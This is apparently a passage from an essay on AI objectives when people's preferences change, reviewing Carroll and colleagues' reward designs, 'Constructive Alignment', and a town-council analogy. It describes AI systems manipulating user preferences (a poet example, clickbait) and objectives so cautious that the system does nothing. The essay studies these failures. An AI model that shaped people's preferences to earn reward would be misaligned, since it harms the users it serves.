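| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in old preferences, or still change them |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives no credit for improving on that course, and harmful influence can still pay |
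| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Some manipulation pays at once, and the system cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | The version that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | Every version the person could become | One dissenting version can block an action |

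Judging by initial preferences can even change those preferences. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to become one, but he hates being one. The assistant keeps encouraging him anyway, because his original self would have approved.

The natural-shifts objective resembles the safe shifts used to penalize recommenders, and has the same problem if the poet's ambition would have lasted without the assistant. Optimizing only one step ahead doesn't reliably help either, because clickbait is rewarded immediately.

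The last objective in the table allows an action only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as doing nothing. From the allowed actions, the system picks one for which no allowed alternative is better for some versions without being worse for others. For Bob, only inaction is allowed. In the town, the rule might forbid the pipes. It would block them if residents could come to think they were a waste of money, even if nobody thinks so yet. The system would then fall back on doing nothing, which is what residents are complaining about.

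Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They also don't rule out a better objective outside those eight. The examples assume perfect knowledge of people's preferences, so having that knowledge would not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved it.

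*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes regulating how a system influences preferences over time instead of looking for one set of preferences to satisfy. People should be able to endorse the changes in their preferences on reflection, and those changes should rest on sound information. These conditions would rule out the comedies but allow accurate well tests. However, somebody would still have to decide what counts as sound information and when a person has reflected enough.

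### When people disagree about what to count

If an objective is based on conditions, somebody also has to choose those conditions, and protesters may be disputing that choice. If the regional government decides to measure only solvent, a resident's objection to secret decisions about the town's money has no effect on the score, however justified it is.

Defenders of such objectives can reply that people agree about some harms. Even a resident who would rather have a school than pipes doesn't think the solvent in the water is good for her. The regional government can score such harms without taking sides in most political disputes.

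But agreeing about a harm doesn't settle how much to spend on reducing it. For example, He and colleagues estimate that China's regulation of industrial water pollution cost the economy more than 800 billion yuan between 2000 and 2007. They say in their presentation that they cannot judge whether the rules were too strict without more information, such as how much people would pay for a cleaner environment.

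Disputes over land can be even harder. Suppose a town council owns a ten-hectare meadow. Families in overcrowded flats want it to build 300 homes there. Neighbours want to keep the meadow for grazing and walking, and a third group says its ancestors are buried there and that nobody should build on it.

The three groups may agree that the council must not let sewage into the stream or leave anyone homeless. These shared standards rule out some plans but don't settle whether to build. The regional government would side with the families if it scored the council on new homes, and with the neighbours if it scored open land. It could count one hectare of meadow as worth 30 homes, but the first two groups disagree about that figure, and the third rejects any exchange rate. If it surveyed everyone's preferences instead, the council would have a reason to change them before the survey.

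The council could instead put the decision to a fair vote and publish its reasons. The regional government could check that the council counted the votes honestly and kept its promises to the losing side. The losers might still protest for years because they think the decision was wrong. If the regional government also scored the council on how soon the protests stopped, the council would again have a reason to quiet the protesters.
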